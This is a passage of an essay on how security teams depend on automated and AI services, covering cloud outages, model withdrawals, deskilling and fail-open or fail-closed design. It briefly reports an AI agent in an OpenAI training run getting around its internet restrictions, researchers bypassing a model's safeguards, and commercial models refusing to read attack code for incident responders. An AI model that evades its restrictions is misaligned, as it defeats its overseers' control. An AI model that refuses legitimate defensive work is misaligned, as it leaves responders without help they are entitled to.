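Google Cloud's Service Control checks whether each request from a customer's program is authorised and within its limits. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, one of the affected companies, reproduces Google's report on how Service Control failed.

On 29 May 2025, Google updated Service Control with a new check that would crash if it read an empty field. Google released the code region by region as a precaution, but no policy then in use triggered the fault. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a new policy with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

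Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the new check everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one large region, so many copies of the service restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

The failure also affected other security services. Persona, which checks people's identities for other companies, listed identity verification among the affected functions in *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025). A community manager for Google's security products, matthewnichols (2025), warned customers that they might have to reload nearly three hours of monitoring data. An intrusion during that time might have gone unnoticed until they reloaded the data.

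Some customers didn't know what was wrong, because their own monitoring ran on Google Cloud. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also disabled its status page.

### A file for the bot detector

Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 came closest to involving AI. The company uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request to a website is to come from a bot. Every few minutes, the model receives a new file listing the traits it uses. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The model normally used about 60 traits, and the software that carries customers' traffic allowed up to 200. When the list exceeded that limit, the software crashed instead of rejecting the file.

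Good and bad versions of the file alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time. Errors began around 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

The model made no scoring errors before the crash. But an older version of the software kept running with the bad file and gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had set Cloudflare to block likely bots turned away large numbers of people.

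Cloudflare also sells Access, which other companies use to check their employees' logins. Most people who tried to log in through it failed until staff set up a bypass at 13:05, though those already logged in could carry on. Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel either, because its login page used another Cloudflare bot check. This might have prevented some customers from turning off the failing protection.

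### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Outages usually end within hours or days because the supplier wants to restore the service. A supplier can also withdraw a service by choice or because a government orders it to.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

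The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method revealed no capabilities that weaker models lacked. Whether or not the order was justified, customers had no time to prepare.

Some defenders lost access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic restored access for some American organisations only after the government agreed on 26 June. But Anthropic doesn't name any security service that stopped working, and there seems to be no public evidence that one did. Both models were three days old when they were withdrawn, so few organisations could have come to rely on them, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A withdrawal after a year of use could do much more damage.

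Anthropic also added a filter to Fable 5 before it came back. The filter blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model instead. This matters for incident response because agents have to read attack code, and commercial models refused to do that for Hugging Face's staff in July. A company's agent could therefore become less useful without any outage.

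OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a less clear example. After an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model, and a security agent uses tools whenever it searches logs or disables an account. If the pause had covered customers, it could have stopped all security agents running on those models.

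There is no good evidence that OpenAI's September pause cut off customers' access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models After Agent Bypasses Internet* describes the pause but doesn't mention any customer losing access. OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters after the Hugging Face incident, so the September pause may also have been internal.

OpenAI expects models to "drive most security work" soon. If that happens, pausing an unsafe model could leave customers without protection, which would give its developer a strong reason to keep it running.

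### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after.

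The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. That is a fall of six percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else that changed at the same time may have affected the result. The centres were busier in the later period, for example, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors lost a skill for good or would recover it after a few weeks without the AI. The result justifies looking for the same effect elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

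Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for security analysts. Microsoft's phishing trial compared analysts with and without an agent in a single session, so it can't show how a year of relying on the agent would affect them. A security team could test its analysts without an agent, once before introducing it and again a year later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their success rate from 80% to 70%, the team would need about 300 test cases each time, so most teams would have to pool their results with others.

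Reliance on automation can also slow people whose skills are intact. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's September training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether it should have been stopped, and they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

### Where senior responders come from

Triage is usually an analyst's first job. If software does it instead, companies will still need senior people to handle unusual attacks and to take over when the system fails, which Bainbridge argued is the hardest part of the job. It isn't obvious where those people will learn these skills.

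However, triage may teach analysts less than it appears to. Experience didn't clearly help the Sydney passport officers or the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial. Analysts who close thousands of alerts without learning the outcomes may not get much better at telling real attacks from false alarms.

Practicing on alerts with known answers could replace some of what people learn from triage. A company might reserve 80 of its 4,000 daily alerts for trainees, who would judge each one before seeing the software's verdict. At ten minutes each, this would take less than two shifts a day. Few of those alerts would be real attacks, so the company would have to mix in old ones. Trainees could also shadow responders during real incidents and spend time in finance or IT, where they would learn which server the payroll depends on.

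All this costs money and doesn't reduce anyone's workload at first. A company may prefer to hire experienced analysts from its competitors, but that works only while some competitors still train new ones.

### When the lock loses power

Every automated control needs a rule for what happens when it breaks. It can fail open, letting everyone through, or fail closed, letting no one through. The better choice depends on whether admitting the wrong people or locking out the right ones does more harm.

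| Control | Harm if it fails open | Harm if it fails closed | A reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire exit | A thief may get in | People may die in a fire | The door always opens from the inside |
| Data centre entrance | An intruder may reach many customers' data | Engineers can't get in to make repairs | The door stays locked, and a guard holds a key |
| Hospital record | Strangers can read private information | A doctor may not learn of an allergy | Staff can open records in an emergency, and someone reviews it later |

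A control doesn't have to fail the same way for everyone. A fire exit, for example, can open for anyone leaving and stay locked to anyone outside. A thief could still set off the alarm and slip in as people come out, but that risk is much smaller than the risk of trapping people inside.

In an emergency, a doctor who normally has no right to a patient's hospital record can give a reason and see it at once, and the system logs what she did. Staff can abuse this out of curiosity, so the hospital has to review the log. Emergency access also doesn't help if the login system is down, so the hospital needs a separate copy of essentials such as allergies and current medicines. That copy may be slightly out of date, and the hospital must also protect it.

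Cloudflare now prefers another option, which it calls "fail stale". If its software can't read a new file, it continues with the last one that worked. The software fails open or closed only if that file is missing too, and Cloudflare has decided case by case which it should do. A door controller could do the same with last night's staff list. It would admit someone the company fired this morning and refuse a new employee on her first day, but nearly everyone else could get to work.

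More debatably, Google promised that Service Control would fail open, meaning that requests still go through when a check breaks. This is sensible for a check on usage limits, where the worst result is that a customer uses too much, but it would be dangerous for a check on whether the sender has any right to the data. Google doesn't state explicitly in its report which checks the promise covers.

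None of these rules helps if the system doesn't detect its own failure. Cloudflare's older software kept scoring every request as a bot, so no fallback started. An agent that has begun to misjudge alerts would also appear to be working. A cap on automatic actions can limit the damage because it applies even when the agent seems to be working normally.

### Keys, spare accounts and slower updates

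Staged updates are the most direct remedy for errors that spread instantly. A supplier sends a change to a small share of machines, watches them, and continues only if they keep working properly. However, the remaining machines have to wait for protection.

Suppose a supplier protects ten million computers, one update in 10,000 crashes every machine it reaches, and each crash costs $500. Sending each update to every machine at once would cost an average of $500,000 in crashes. Sending it to 1% of machines an hour before the rest would cut that to $5,000, if the faults show up within the hour. The wait is worth it unless it leads to more than $495,000 in extra attack damage, which is equivalent to 99 infected laptops at the $5,000 each used in the earlier comparison. Most updates probably wouldn't reach that threshold, but one sent during a fast-moving attack might, so the supplier needs someone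 who can decide to skip the wait.

Staged releases need to cover data and settings as well as code. Google had released its new check gradually, but the blank policy that triggered the crash went everywhere at once. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first, when a different near-instant change affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare says it has since built a system to release settings gradually. In one service, free customers get changes first, so they are more exposed to faulty ones. CrowdStrike has also adopted staged releases for its rules, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

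Emergency accounts let staff repair a login system without logging in through it. Cloudflare needed this kind of access because it protects its own systems with its own products. Before the outages, only a handful of people could use its emergency routes, and those gave access to few tools. It has since created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. An intruder could also use these backup routes to get around normal security, so the company has to keep the credentials offline, raise an alarm whenever anyone uses them, and test them often enough to know that they work.

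Physical keys provide a backup for doors when the automated system fails. They work without power or a network, but people can lose or copy them, and a mechanical lock doesn't record who opened it. Keeping the keys in a sealed cabinet with a guard and a paper register addresses most of these problems, but only if the organization still employs a guard.

A second supplier is the most expensive remedy, and it can easily protect less than expected because the two suppliers may share a weakness. Suppose each is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of one supplier's outages come from a cloud service that both use, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. Persona's customers found out in June 2025 that their identity checks depended on Google Cloud. Two models from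 the same developer can also share a weakness. In February 2026, a faulty change to one safety filter disrupted all of the Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service for nearly two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026).

The company would also have to pay for two products, train staff on both and give both access to its systems. A cheaper option is to keep simple rules ready for the few actions that matter most, such as ending login sessions from unfamiliar devices. These rules would miss more attacks than an AI agent would, but they don't depend on a model that someone else can switch off.

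Drills show whether these preparations work. Facebook had often rehearsed losing a whole data centre region, but never the network connecting its data centres. When that network failed, the experience from those rehearsals still helped staff restart everything safely. Cloudflare ran an exercise with more than 200 people in April 2026. If it lasted four hours, it took about 100 working days of staff time. A drill can also cause the outage it simulates, which is a reason to begin with one building or one team.

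### Five minutes of battery

People who favour automation can reply that manual operation is fragile too. Staff forget procedures, keys go missing, and the person who knew how to restart the server may have left. Manual operation may also be impossible at the present scale.

At the office with 10,000 employees, a guard who needs 30 seconds to check each person's papers would take 83 hours to admit everyone. Ten guards would take about eight hours, a full workday. In a security operations center that receives 4,000 alerts a day, five analysts could investigate 240 of them in a shift, or 6%.

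An incident at a Google data centre in Britain illustrates both sides of the argument. On 20 October 2026, an underground cable fault cut the site's power. An automatic controller should have started the generators, but it detected voltage on a second line that staff had disconnected for repairs, and treated the supply as healthy. Staff tried to switch the load remotely, but the controller blocked them for the same reason. The batteries, designed to last about five minutes, ran out before staff could finish switching to a standby supply by hand. Power returned about an hour after the fault, and most customers' services about five hours after that.

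The automation caused the failure, and people repaired it too slowly to prevent the outage. Google has since rewritten the emergency procedure so that staff can complete the manual steps before the batteries run out, and they now practise it twice per shift. A small team guarding one critical site can practise that often, but few companies could do so for every automated control.

A fallback therefore has to involve less work than normal operation. The office could admit only the people who must be on site and ask the rest to work from home. The SOC could freeze risky changes, such as new bank details, and watch only the payroll server, the backups and the administrators' accounts. It would have to choose those priorities beforehand, because the software that normally ranks the alerts would be down.
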